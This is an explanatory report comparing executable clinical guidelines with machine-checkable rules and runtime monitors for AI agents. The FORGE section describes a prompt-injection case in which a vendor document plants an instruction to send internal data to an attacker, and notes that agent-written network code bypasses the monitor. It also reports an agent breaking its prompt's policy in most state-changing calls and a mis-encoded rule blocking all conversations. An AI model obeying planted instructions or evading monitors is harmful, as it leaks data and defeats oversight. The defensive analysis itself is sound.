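# What executable clinical guidelines teach about writing machine-checkable rules for AI agents

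## Executable guidelines and rules for AI agents: the background

A clinical guideline is a published set of recommendations for the care of patients with a given condition, such as high blood pressure or acute stroke. An executable guideline states those recommendations in a formal language so that a computer can apply them to a patient's record. Researchers in medical informatics, the study of computing in health care, have worked on this translation since the late 1980s, usually under the term "computer-interpretable guideline", and have documented in detail what made it hard. Companies and public bodies now face a similar task with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, such as sending a payment or changing a booking. These institutions have written rules for their agents and want a program to check the agents' actions against them.

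### Clinical guidelines and the case for computing them

Clinical guidelines in their present form date from about 1990, and concern about cost helped bring them about. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Congress created a federal research agency in 1989 partly out of frustration with rising spending and wide variation in medical practice. The agency asked the Institute, an advisory body, to help with its guideline programme. The Institute's 1990 definition covered any systematically developed statement that helps practitioners and patients decide on appropriate care in specific circumstances. Its narrower 2011 definition requires a guideline to draw on a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives.

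Medical specialty societies, disease advocacy groups, government-backed task forces, health plans and commercial companies all write clinical guidelines. By 2011 they had produced thousands, which varied widely in quality and often conflicted. The evidence behind recommendations also varies. In one set of bulletins for obstetricians and gynaecologists, good and consistent scientific evidence supported only 29 percent of the recommendations. Authors can signal such differences with formal ratings and with words such as "must", "should" and "may", which mark how binding a rule is. The Institute of Medicine meant guidelines to aid a clinician's decision, not dictate it, so an author can leave gaps that a trained reader can fill but a conventional program cannot.

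The main reason to give guidelines to a computer is that clinicians found the paper versions hard to use. Sutton, Taylor and Earle (2006), in *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines*, report that health professionals complained that guidelines on high blood pressure were cumbersome, too complex and too numerous. They also cite a trial in which a computerised guideline affected care more than the same guideline on paper. *Computer-interpretable clinical guidelines* (2013), a review of the field's methods, gives the usual rationale that advice about one patient, at the moment of decision, is more likely than a narrative document to change what clinicians do.

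Another reason was duplicated labour, because each hospital that wanted a guideline in its software has generally had to translate it separately. HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a current standard from an organisation that sets formats for health data, lists the drawbacks as redundant work and a risk of translation errors, which can make the same guideline run differently at different sites.

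### A short history of guideline languages

The early rule systems served the hospitals that built them. HELP began operating at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City in 1967, first supporting a heart catheterisation laboratory and an intensive care unit. *The HELP hospital information system* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999) describes how it grew into a hospital-wide system with clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians advice, reminders or alerts about a particular patient. The Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis had its own rule language, CARE. ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment, followed around the start of the 1980s.

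In 1989 a group from universities, government and industry met at a Columbia University retreat centre and drew on HELP and CARE to design a common language, the Arden Syntax. *Evolution of the Arden Syntax* (Jenders, Adlassnig and colleagues, 2018) describes how the standards body ASTM adopted the language in 1992, HL7 took it over in 1998, and several commercial vendors built it into their products. The designers had wanted clinicians without programming skills to write and check the rules. Hospitals instead hired programmers and knowledge engineers, who asked for loops, objects and other features of ordinary programming languages. The language gained these features but became somewhat harder to read.

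An Arden module holds the logic for a single decision. Managing a chronic disease takes many decisions over months or years, and in the late 1990s research groups built languages that could describe whole plans of care:

- EON (1996) automated treatment that follows a set protocol.
- PROforma (1997) described care as a network of actions, enquiries, decisions and plans.
- GLIF, the Guideline Interchange Format (1998), offered institutions a common format for sharing guidelines.
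- Asbru (1998) concentrated on guidelines in which timing matters.
- PRODIGY, from the same period, supported British general practitioners.

In the early 2000s, six American research groups worked together on the SAGE project, which aimed to run one encoded guideline on many different clinical information systems. *Computer-Interpretable Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a review that Sonnenberg and Hagerty wrote in 2006 and that went online in 2018, found no dominant system for encoding guidelines and identified the lack of an agreed medical vocabulary as the main difficulty.

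FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) defines common structures for health data, and Clinical Quality Language expresses the logic that runs over them. HL7 combines the two in its guideline standard, whose third version was at the ballot stage in late 2026. According to the standard, shared content still needs local mapping, vendor integration, staffing and maintenance. Use of executable guidelines has lagged well behind research. In *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?*, Gatta, Vallati and colleagues (2020) judged that real applications were limited because clinicians didn't understand the underlying models well or trust them, and because the guidelines weren't connected to electronic records.

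### What institutions write for AI agents

An institution's policy for an agent sets out what the agent may, must or must not do. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives some typical clauses: the agent may send money only to known counterparties, may not modify basic-economy bookings, and must get the user's explicit confirmation before a destructive action. Rules like these can shape behaviour either because the model reads them as text or because a check outside the model applies them.

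Training is the deeper way of relying on the model's reading. AI developers publish long documents describing how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. A developer can use such a document to write or grade training examples, so that the model learns to act in line with it even in situations nobody listed in advance. Training produces a disposition spread through the model's parameters, which an auditor cannot inspect and test clause by clause.

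Operators can also put a policy in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. A prompt is much easier to change than a trained model, but the model still has to interpret the policy. Yu and colleagues tested this approach with an agent in τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. With the airline's policy in its prompt and no other safeguard, the agent broke the policy in 234 of the 353 tool calls that changed something, or 66.3 percent. The agent ran on an open-weight model of 26 billion parameters, so the figure is a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. It does show that an agent can finish a task while breaking a rule stated in its prompt.

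The external route begins with encoding, in which a person or a language model (the encoder) translates a written rule into a formal, machine-checkable constraint. A program can detect violations of such a constraint from recorded facts, without interpreting prose. A runtime monitor then checks each action the agent proposes against the constraints and can block it. *NOMOS* describes such a monitor for tool calls.

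*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) contains a small example of the encoding step, for an assistant in a car. Under the written policy, switching on the air conditioning requires the assistant to close every window that is open more than 20 percent. A language model turns this into a comparison between each window's sensor reading and the number 20. With the windows at 25, 100, 0 and 10 percent, the program lists two to close. (It passes the list to the agent as an obligation, together with the sensor readings.)

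Tools for external checking have multiplied quickly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) discusses six earlier systems, including Progent, NeMo Guardrails and AgentSpec, and adds another, FORGE. Some run fixed code, while others call a second language model during the check. This looks much like guideline research around 2000, when several groups were building rival formalisms for roughly the same job.

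External checking is closer to an executable guideline than a constitution is. Both external checking and executable guidelines start from a prose document, need an encoder, and end in a program that applies a formal rule to stored facts, such as a patient's laboratory results or an agent's pending payment. A constitution has no encoded form, so much of the clinical record about data and software does not apply directly to it. The problems of wording still apply, since someone or something has to decide what "serious harm" covers. A monitor cannot simply replace a constitution, however. Yu and colleagues limit theirs to tool calls and leave out rules about what an agent may say.

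Executable guidelines and agent rules differ in one way that matters throughout this report. An Arden module typically ends in a message to a clinician, who can ignore it, whereas a gate on tool calls has no human reader who can ignore its output. When Yu and colleagues had a language model encode the clause "authenticate the user before any action", it produced a rule that blocked every tool for an unauthenticated user, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past that point. An agent stuck in this way would show perfect conformance (agreement between its behaviour and the encoded rule) while defeating the purpose of the clause. Their compiler includes a step to catch such defects before deployment.

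### Five recurring difficulties

Wording is *ambiguous* when a reader can take it in two or more distinct ways. A street sign that forbids parking on "Monday and Friday mornings" may or may not allow parking on Monday afternoon. The airline policy in τ²-bench has an ambiguous clause about confirmation. On a stricter reading, the unguarded agent violated the policy in 66.3 percent of its state-changing calls. On a more permissive reading, which treats the changes as a batch, the violation rate for the same behaviour was 36.8 percent. Sutton and colleagues met ambiguity at the start of their project on high blood pressure. Although the lead clinician had already prepared a customised paper version of the British guideline, the team's discussions still turned up points that needed further clinical input.

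With *vagueness*, by contrast, people roughly agree on what a word means but not on exactly where it stops applying. "Water the plant when the soil is dry" is clear for dust and for mud, but not for slightly damp soil. Words such as "severe" and "promptly" are vague in the same way in guidelines and policies. An encoder can pick a cut-off, which adds precision that the author never supplied, or can represent the vagueness itself. Jenders and colleagues explain that version 2.9 of the Arden Syntax allowed the second option by adding fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. However, a gate that must either allow or block a payment still needs a cut-off.

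Even a perfectly worded rule depends on *data binding*, the link between a term in the rule and the fields or codes in which a local system stores the matching fact. A phone reminder to "call Grandmother on her birthday" works only if the phone can connect "Grandmother" with a contact saved as "Rose M." and find a date in the right field. The designers of the Arden Syntax had no standard data model to rely on, so they let each hospital write its own database queries inside curly braces. Anyone who imported a rule had to rewrite those queries, and researchers in medical informatics have called this the "curly braces problem" ever since. Jenders and colleagues stress that it affects any language for sharing such knowledge. Agent builders face a version of it too, since some of the candidate rules in *NOMOS* referred to arguments that the tool in question does not accept.

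*Local adaptation* occurs when an institution changes a shared rule to fit its own data, workflow, law or resources. Hospitals do this openly, and Gatta and colleagues describe it as a reasonable trade-off between the best outcome and the resources available. It is hard to tell a sensible adjustment from a change that defeats the rule's purpose.

*Version drift* sets in later. It is the growing mismatch between a rule's written text, its encoded form and the system it runs on, as each changes separately. In *CORTEX*, Keerthana and Gupta (2026) give an invented example in which a rule allows a service from age 50, one revision lowers the limit to 45, and the next raises it to 49. A person aged 48 qualifies only under the second version. If an agent reuses its correct verdict from that version after the limit rises to 49, it will be wrong, although nothing about the person has changed. Keerthana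 and Gupta propose tying every stored verdict to the exact version of the rule behind it, but they acknowledge that this cannot help with a revision that nobody has registered in the system.

### How far the comparison reaches

Few people have directly studied how much of what medical informatics learned about writing, encoding, sharing and maintaining guidelines holds for machine-checkable rules on AI agents. Some recent work does bring the two kinds of rule together. Keerthana and Gupta ran one procedure on synthetic cases from both clinical and policy domains, but they were testing whether an agent can safely reuse past work. VerClin, the system in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (2026), compiles clinical guidelines into executable rules and uses the matching ones to steer a language model's medical answers. It does not verify the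 finished answer against the rules, and it applies guidelines to AI without comparing guideline encoding with policy encoding.

Most predictions about agents from the clinical record are therefore inferences by analogy, and some are stronger than others. Predictions about language are the safest, because the same words cause trouble in clinical guidelines and agent policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) reaches the same point without drawing on medicine. It says that a correct translation would make the written policy and the formal one agree on every authorisation decision, but that nobody can check this directly because natural language "admits ambiguity at every level". Predictions about data and maintenance are less secure, because a company that writes an agent's policy may also control the tools and records the policy refers to. Organisations that write national guidelines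 almost never have that control.

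## How a written rule becomes an executable one

Clinical encoders and agent builders both work in stages, and at each stage a person or program has to add details that the prose left out. For example, a nurse could follow the invented recommendation "check blood pressure if none is recorded in 12 months" without further explanation, but a computer needs instructions that specify when to look for a reading, which patients the rule covers, what counts as a blood pressure reading, where the hospital stores its readings, and what to do if there are none.

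### The parts of an Arden module

The group that met in 1989 to design the Arden Syntax first decided what kinds of medical knowledge hospitals could share. Many diagnostic programs needed whole sets of rules that fired together, and the group left those aside (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993, *The arden syntax for medical logic modules*). It chose rules that are useful on their own, such as a warning that a newly ordered antibiotic is unsafe for a patient whose laboratory results show poor kidney function. Each rule became a Medical Logic Module, a text file with labelled slots.

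Four slots define most of what a module does. The evoke slot holds the trigger, often the arrival of a particular item in the patient database. The data slot fetches facts from that database and gives them short names. The logic slot tests a condition on those facts, and the action slot specifies what to do if the condition is true, such as send a message or start another module.

Pryor and Hripcsak's sample module concerns an antibiotic combination that can lower the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The module runs whenever the laboratory stores a neutrophil count. It fetches the last two counts from the past week and checks for an order for the combination. If the patient is taking it and the latest count is below 1,000 per cubic millimetre and falling, the module writes a caution.

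In the same style, the blood pressure rule could look like this:

```
data:
  check_in := event {storage of clinic check-in};
  bp_found := read exist ({blood pressure}
              where it occurred within the past 12 months);
evoke:
  check_in;
logic:
  if bp_found then conclude false; else conclude true; endif;
action:
  write 'No blood pressure in the past 12 months. Please check it.';
```

To fill the evoke slot, the encoder has to choose a trigger, which the original recommendation leaves open. A reading that nobody took produces no event, so the encoder has to tie the module to something that does happen, such as a clinic check-in or a nightly run over all patients. The nightly run would also find people who never come in, but someone would then have to phone them.

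Only the text in curly braces is local. Time expressions and operators such as "exist" or "maximum" belong to the shared language. A compiler merges the two. In Pryor and Hripcsak's example, it turns a request for the highest potassium value of the past three days into a single database query that nobody needs to read or edit.

Much of the difficulty comes from judgments a human reader makes without noticing. A doctor reading a chart would ignore a potassium result from four years ago, and would suspect a laboratory error if the value were 56.6 millimoles per litre, more than ten times the normal level. Pryor and Hripcsak point out that no human filters an automatic module's queries, so the module's author must foresee every such case. The blood pressure module above would accept a mistyped reading of 12 over 8 and then send no reminder for a year.

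The remaining slots describe the module itself, including its author, version, purpose and supporting literature. One holds the name of the specialist who validated the module at a given hospital. A hospital must leave this slot blank when it shares the module, and the receiving hospital accepts responsibility for the module's use by filling in the slot. Another slot records whether the module is in production, in research, in testing or expired.

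### GLIF3's three levels

An Arden module puts the clinical idea and the local database query in the same file. GLIF3, the third version of the Guideline Interchange Format, separates them. In *GLIF3*, Boxwala, Peleg and colleagues (2004) describe three levels at which an encoder can express a guideline. The blood pressure rule would pass through them roughly as follows.

- The conceptual flowchart is for people. One box contains the question "Blood pressure reading in the past 12 months?" An arrow for "no" leads to "Check blood pressure", and an arrow for "yes" leads on to the rest of the visit.
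- The computable specification turns the question into a formal test. It is true if the patient's record contains at least one observation of the type "blood pressure" with a date in the 12 months before today. Every term needs a definition and every branch needs a destination.
- The implementable specification fits the rule to one institution. "Blood pressure" now points to, say, two columns in that hospital's table of vital signs, and "check blood pressure" creates an entry in the task list its nurses use.

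At the computable level, a program can check whether the logic is complete and consistent. Even for this small rule, it could find that no branch covers a patient whose only reading has no date, or that another rule in the same guideline gives the opposite advice. It cannot determine whether 12 months was the right interval, or whether the person who drew the flowchart understood the guideline.

Boxwala and colleagues also ran encoded guidelines against real patient data to test whether the recommendations were appropriate. Each institution still has to do the lowest level of the work itself. *Mapping computerized clinical guidelines to electronic medical records* presents a tool for mapping a guideline's data items to the local record system, and describes this mapping as a requirement for sharing a GLIF3 guideline.

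### HL7's levels, from narrative to local content

HL7's current guideline standard has four levels. It resembles GLIF3 because HL7 adapted the levels from a 2011 framework whose first author, Aziz Boxwala, had also led the GLIF3 paper. HL7's *FHIR Clinical Guidelines*, an earlier release of the standard, lists who typically writes each level. The wording of the blood pressure rule in the table is illustrative.

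| Level | Typical author | The blood pressure rule at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative (L1) | Guideline developers | "Check blood pressure if none is recorded in 12 months", with the evidence and the strength of the recommendation |
| Semi-structured (L2) | Clinical experts | When an adult arrives for a clinic visit and the record has no blood pressure from the past 12 months, remind the nurse to measure it |
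| Structured (L3) | Knowledge engineers | Event: start of visit. Condition: no observation with a standard blood pressure code in the past 12 months. Action: propose a measurement |
| Executable (L4) | Local implementers | One clinic's software looks up its own code for blood pressure and shows the reminder on the nurse's check-in screen |

The condition at the structured level goes into Clinical Quality Language. In simplified form:

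```
define "Recent blood pressure":
  [Observation: "Blood pressure"] BP
    where BP.effective 12 months or less before Now()

define "Needs a check":
  not exists "Recent blood pressure"
```

The name "Blood pressure" in this code refers to a value set, a published list of standard codes that count as a blood pressure observation. The event, condition and action have much the same roles as Arden's evoke, logic and action slots. Unlike Arden's, the data definitions don't have to be local from the start. An institution that stores its readings under the standard codes could use the definitions unaltered, while others have to map their own codes to the list.

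HL7 prescribes four steps for getting from one level to the next: select, represent, translate and validate. The version at the ballot stage adds a fifth step, package, in which the team prepares a versioned release and names an owner for its maintenance. The select and represent steps need at least a clinical expert, a health informaticist and a terminologist, who chooses the medical codes. Engineers who know the formal languages join for the translate step.

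Most of the interpretation happens in the represent step, where the team rewrites the recommendation as what HL7 calls "clinical pseudo-code". HL7's worked example comes from the US guideline on prescribing opioids. The recommendation is to prescribe "the lowest effective dosage" to patients who are starting opioids, and to use caution if treatment continues. The pseudo-code is far more specific, applying when a clinician prescribes certain opioids to an outpatient aged 18 or over, totaling at least 50 morphine milligram equivalents, a unit for comparing the strength of different opioids. It excludes patients in active cancer treatment, identified by at least two office visits in the past 12 months with a cancer specialist present, or at least two with a cancer diagnosis. For a drug taken only as needed, the calculation uses the highest permitted dose.

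The recommendation's wording contains none of these numbers, so someone had to choose each one. HL7 asks teams to keep such decisions and their reasons alongside the finished rules, and to record who settled each open question. Many of the decisions become settings that a local site can change.

The team also has to decide how much the computer should do. From least to most ambitious, the options are a message on the screen, a proposed order that the clinician can accept, and a description of the whole workflow through to the completed action. For the blood pressure rule, these would be a reminder, a draft order for a measurement, and a process that continues until a new reading is in the record. HL7 regards the last option as much more work because clinics organise their workflows differently.

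Some parts of a guideline never get past the early levels. *A Mobile Clinical Decision Support Tool for Pediatric Cardiovascular Risk-Reduction* describes removing every statement that did not concern an individual patient, then asking the chair of the expert panel that wrote the guideline to review the conversion as it progressed.

Validation compares the structured rule with what its authors intended. HL7 calls for expert review and for at least one test case in which the rule should fire and one in which it should not. For the blood pressure rule, these could be a patient whose last reading was 13 months ago and another whose last reading was 11 months ago. A reading from exactly 12 months ago would make a useful third case, because the original sentence is ambiguous about it.

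HL7 describes the levels as a continuum, and even formal code still requires judgement. The eCQI Resource Center's *Levels of knowledge representation for CPG*, a US government glossary, notes that interpretation may still be subjective at the structured level. Another response is to improve the text before anyone encodes it. *Solving pain points in guideline development and implementation using human‐centered design* describes a working group that found gaps in the existing checklists and wrote a new one to help guideline developers write clearer narrative text.

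### Compiling a policy for an agent

The agent pipeline does similar work much faster, and can do it without a team. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, a language model encodes an in-car assistant's policy at the first turn of a conversation. The system, AgentGuardUtil, stores the compiled rules under a hash of the policy, a short code computed from the text, and reuses them on later turns as long as the text stays the same.

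In the first of its two passes, the compiler splits compound clauses until each rule has one condition and one remedy. It gives every rule a type, such as precondition, prohibition or confirmation, and lists the tools whose use triggers it. The requirement itself is still an instruction in words, so the rules are organised but a program cannot yet evaluate them. This is close to HL7's semi-structured level.

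In the second pass, the compiler tries to translate the rules that depend on the car's state into executable form. It has access to the assistant's real tools and the arguments they accept. If it cannot validate the arguments of a required action, it drops the executable form and the rule becomes advisory. This prevents a bad translation from forcing an invalid command, but it also means that a failed translation can make a binding clause advisory without anyone at the manufacturer having decided that it should be.

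### The window rule, step by step

The air-conditioning clause tells the assistant to "automatically close all windows if they are open more than 20%". The first pass turns this into rule 011. Its type is "auto-action", meaning something the assistant must do unprompted, and its trigger is the tool that sets the air conditioning. The second pass produces a tuple, an ordered list with five parts:

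```
⟨ get_vehicle_window_positions,
  window_*_position,
  >,
  20,
  open_close_window(⟨item⟩, 0) ⟩
```

The first entry is the tool that reads the window positions. The second is a pattern for the names of the relevant fields, with the asterisk standing for "driver", "passenger" and so on. The comparison sign and the number form the test. The last entry is a template for the required action, setting the matching window to 0 (fully closed).

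Suppose the driver asks for air conditioning, and the assistant drafts a single command to switch it on. The draft activates rule 011. If the assistant has not yet looked at the windows, a separate check holds the draft until it does. The readings are 25 for the driver's window, 100 for the passenger's, and 0 and 10 for the two in the rear.

The program first estimates what the car will look like after the draft has run. Switching on the air conditioning moves no windows, so the estimate is still 25, 100, 0 and 10. It then tests each number against the threshold. Both 25 and 100 are greater than 20, while 0 and 10 are not. For the two windows that meet the condition, it fills in the template:

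```
open_close_window(DRIVER, 0)
open_close_window(PASSENGER, 0)
```

Finally, the program removes any action that the assistant has already taken or included in the draft. Here there are none, so the program returns both obligations to the assistant with the readings that produced them. When the assistant adds the two commands, the estimate for both windows changes to 0, no obligations remain, and the draft passes.

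Estimating the later state also lets the program catch problems before they happen. If the assistant drafted commands to turn on the air conditioning and open every window to 50 percent, the program would estimate that all four windows will be at 50 percent and require the assistant to close them.

The sentence is unusually precise, but encoding it still involved choices. A window at exactly 20 percent stays open, and "close" means all the way to 0, not down to 20. Both choices follow the text closely, but the scope of the rule is less certain. In the published definitions, a rule is active if a trigger tool appears in the draft or has already run in the conversation. The encoded rule could therefore apply when a driver opens a window ten minutes after the air conditioning came on, a case the sentence doesn't clearly cover. The trigger and the tuple, as printed, also don't distinguish switching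 the air conditioning on from switching it off. The software may handle both cases properly, but a reviewer who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to ask about either.

AgentGuardUtil is better at repairing drafts than at refusing them. It sends a faulty draft back for revision a limited number of times. If definite faults remain, it asks for one last revision, possibly from a stronger model. The published algorithm does not check that last revision before it takes effect. A check that crashes is ignored, so that a defective check cannot block a good draft. If the compiler produced no rule for a clause, drafts are not checked against that clause.

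### A rule in Datalog

A stricter design blocks the action. FORGE, the runtime monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, applies rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language.

The paper's main example is an agent that has to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary to its user. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The written policy forbids sending information to an external recipient if untrusted input has influenced the message and the message carries sensitive data. In Datalog, this takes one line:

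```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol in the middle means "if", and the commas mean "and". The program must deny action *a* if *a* sends something outside, untrusted input has influenced it, and it carries a secret. Further rules define the terms on the right. Two of them define "tainted":

```
Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
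```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because the second condition refers to taint itself, taint can pass along a chain of any length, such as from a document to a summary to an email. The same kind of rule tracks how secrets spread.

To apply the rules, FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each event to those it may depend on. In the example, the vendor's document arrives in event 3, a sensitive internal file arrives in event 5, and the agent attempts the email in event 6. Event 6 depends on both earlier events, so it is tainted through event 3 and carries a secret through event 5. Because the email also goes to an external address, the program derives a denial. The same email would pass if it depended only on a public document, so a filter that checked only the email command could not distinguish the two cases.

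FORGE deliberately treats anything a language model writes as dependent on every message in the history the model received, so it errs toward blocking too much. One untrusted document taints everything the model writes while that document is in its history, including sentences unrelated to it.

A policy can contain rules that allow actions and rules that deny them, and a denial always overrides a permission. If no rule allows or denies an action, the operator's chosen default applies. Datalog suits such policies because, with some limits on the use of "not", evaluation always finishes and gives the same answer for the same facts.

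The blood pressure rule would fit in this language too:

```
Remind(p) :- CheckedIn(p), not RecentBloodPressure(p).
```

Datalog treats anything it cannot derive from its facts as false. A blood pressure reading taken at another hospital would therefore count as no reading, as in the Arden version. For an agent, the effect of a missing fact depends on the rule. A rule that denies actions without an approval will block a legitimate action if nobody logged its approval. A rule that denies actions influenced by untrusted input will let a dangerous action through if nobody labelled the document that influenced it as untrusted.

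### What a runtime monitor guarantees

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the deployed rules deny it. The check happens outside the model, so this holds whatever the model's reasoning and however persuasive the planted instruction. The guarantee depends on two conditions.

One assumption behind the guarantee is that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it has any effect. FORGE intercepts calls to tools and common web libraries. If the agent writes code that opens its own network connection, the connection bypasses the monitor and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

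The other is that the facts are correct. Some facts are easy to get right, such as the name of the tool or the address on an email, but others need interpretation. For example, one of FORGE's rules for airline customer service decides whether to allow a cancellation based partly on the customer's reason, which a program has to extract from the conversation. A policy author can also let a rule call a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The monitor will then apply the rule exactly, but to a fact that may be wrong.

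Even when both conditions hold, the monitor enforces the rule as encoded, regardless of what the text meant, so it would also enforce the authentication lockout that Yu and colleagues found. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* states that translation by a language model carries no formal guarantee, since the model may omit a clause, misstate a condition or invent a rule. It calls for two checks before deployment. A coverage check looks for requirements in the text that no formal rule represents, and a faithfulness check looks for formal rules that the text does not support. Software can also search the rules for contradictions and redundancies. When a check fails, the cause may be a bad translation or an ambiguity in the policy, and in either case somebody has to revise the Datalog.

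Some rules allow an action only if certain other actions came before it. In one of FORGE's test systems, which studies the side effects of drugs, an agent may query a US government database only after a supervisor has approved it in the same session. In another, a coding agent may publish its changes only after security scans have covered its latest edits. The command looks the same whether it is permitted or forbidden, so a monitor can distinguish the two cases only if it keeps a record of earlier events.

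### The two pipelines side by side

The pipelines differ most in who does the middle stages. HL7 expects several specialists to work between the published text and the running software. AgentGuardUtil has no human step there, while FORGE lets a person write the rules directly or have a model draft them for validation before deployment.

| Stage | Clinical guideline | Human judgement | Agent policy | Human judgement |
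|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the text | Narrative recommendation (L1) | Developers weigh the evidence and decide how strongly to recommend | Written policy | The institution decides what the agent may, must and must not do |
| Making it explicit | GLIF3 flowchart; pseudo-code and data dictionary (L2) | Clinical experts settle who, when and what counts, and often choose thresholds | Typed rules with trigger tools | None in AgentGuardUtil beyond its designers' choice of rule types |
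| Formalising | Arden logic; GLIF3 computable specification; L3 | Engineers and terminologists choose codes and expressions | Five-part tuple or Datalog rule | The rule's author, if a person writes it; otherwise none |
| Checking the translation | Consistency checks, expert review and test cases | Experts compare the rule with its intent | Validation of tool arguments; coverage and faithfulness checks | In FORGE, someone revises the rules when a check fails |
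| Connecting to facts | Arden's braces; GLIF3 implementable specification; L4 | Local staff map terms and adjust the workflow | Tool outputs, event records and labels | The operator decides what counts as untrusted or sensitive |
| Running | Message or proposed order | The clinician accepts or ignores it | Correction or block | Usually none, unless the rule requires a person's approval |

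## Studies of wording: how readers interpret the same rule

An encoder who has to invent a threshold or a trigger is often working from a sentence that other people would read differently. Some researchers have analysed guideline texts and classified what was unclear in them. Others have given the same wording to many readers, more recently including language models, and compared their answers.

### Kinds of unclear wording

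In 2005 Codish and Shiffman published a model of ambiguity and vagueness in guideline recommendations. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta and Kastner, 2021) cites it in a checklist that helps guideline writers find and repair unclear wording. Work in this area distinguishes three kinds of ambiguity, which can occur in a phrase, in the grammar, or between recommendations.

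A phrase is semantically ambiguous when it has more than one possible meaning. The 2012 Canadian asthma guideline suggested that certain patients use a single inhaler, containing a particular pair of drugs, for both daily control and quick relief. A reader could interpret this as applying only to patients who already take that pair of drugs, or as advice to switch the others to those drugs.

Syntactic ambiguity comes from sentence structure, as in Gupta and Kastner's example of the pattern "A or B and C". Suppose nurses following a guideline must refer patients with "chest pain or breathlessness and a fast pulse". A patient with chest pain and a normal pulse needs a referral if the sentence means A or (B and C), but not if it means (A or B) and C. The encoder must choose one meaning to write the rule in a programming language.

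Pragmatic ambiguity arises when two recommendations conflict, or when a guideline gives no instructions for a common situation. The asthma guideline also had a conflict, because another section recommended that clinicians consider adding a different drug for the same patients, and neither section explained which option came first. A clinician can weigh the two, but a program that contains both rules will issue both pieces of advice.

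Gupta and Kastner treat vague words such as "adequate", "frequently" and "few" separately. They call them "weasel" words and ask authors to define them or replace them with numbers.

*Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness* reviewed 34 written definitions, from nine institutions, for finding patients with a given condition in health records. All 34 omitted details, which made them ambiguous or vague, even though they were written for other institutions to turn into programs. Staff at those institutions had to ask the authors for clarification, and when they asked by private email, the next institution could not see the answers.

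Repairing a vague sentence usually means adding detail. One of Gupta and Kastner's examples is advice to lower LDL cholesterol "aggressively" in older adults at risk of heart disease and similar events. In their improved version, family physicians prescribe a statin to high-risk adults aged 60 and over to cut LDL by at least 50 percent. This is much easier to encode, but someone had to choose the added details, as in HL7's opioid example, and an encoder who chooses them without the guideline panel is making clinical policy.

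### Vagueness that authors choose

Authors sometimes leave a word vague on purpose because the evidence does not support a number or the panel cannot agree on one. Gupta and Kastner, drawing on Codish and Shiffman, ask authors to acknowledge such vagueness and give the reason for it.

Their example is a recommendation that some people with type 2 diabetes need only "infrequent" checks of their own blood glucose. The improved version recommends checking once or twice a week, with a note that the evidence did not support any specific frequency, so the panel chose this one by consensus. The example goes further than the advice it illustrates, since it replaces the vague word instead of explaining it. The note matters because an encoder who copies only "once or twice a week" into a rule gives an educated guess the same force as a well-tested dose limit.

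Better drafting cannot remove all vagueness. *Vagueness in Medicine* (Hofmann, 2021) argues that many medical phenomena have no sharp boundaries, so borderline cases would remain even if every term were carefully defined. No fact about such a phenomenon makes one cut-off the right one.

Wording can also be a compromise among the people who have to approve it. GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence and recommendations, originally called its lower grade of recommendation "weak". *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* describes how some panel members rejected the word because they feared policymakers would use it as an excuse to do nothing. The group behind a guideline on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections chose "conditional" instead, which its panellists readily accepted. The new word prompts readers to think about what the recommendation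 depends on. A program can take those conditions into account only if somebody lists them, which might reopen the argument.

### How binding is "should"?

Obligation words cause a different problem for an encoder, who must decide whether a rule should block an action, prompt a reminder or do nothing. Guideline authors use these words inconsistently. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* found 42 different main verbs in 448 recommendations based at least partly on expert opinion. "Should", "recommend", "consider", "may" and "suggest" were among the most common.

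Researchers at Yale measured how much obligation such words convey. They invited all 1,332 people registered for the 2008 annual conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and 445 completed the survey. More than half of the respondents had helped develop guidelines, and 30 percent provided health care. They read a clinical scenario and recommendations containing 12 different obligation words or phrases. For each one, they set a slider between 0 (no obligation) and 100 (full obligation) to show how binding they thought the authors meant it to be.

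"Must" had a median rating of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" a median of 33. "Should" and the remaining terms fell in between, with answers so spread out that their ranges overlapped. An encoder can therefore treat "must" as a strict requirement with some confidence, but participants did not agree on how strong "should" is. "May" is also difficult to encode, because the typical participant read it as a weak obligation, while in formal logic it grants permission and creates no obligation.

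These findings are limited because only a third of those invited took part, participants saw just one scenario, and people who attend such a conference know more about guidelines than most clinicians do. In a German survey, guideline developers often rated negative recommendations as more binding than the matching positive ones.

Later evidence links wording to what doctors intend to do. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, surveyed 1,081 physicians and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries. They presented a strong and a weak recommendation for a treatment, and one of each against it. Given the strong recommendation for the treatment, 87 percent would treat every eligible patient. Given the weak one, 9 percent would treat everyone, 47 percent would treat selected patients and 44 percent would only consider treatment. Asked how many of 100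 eligible patients they would treat, participants gave an average of 88 for the strong recommendation and 46 for the weak one. The answers for the weak recommendation varied much more, and a quarter of the participants felt unable to name a number.

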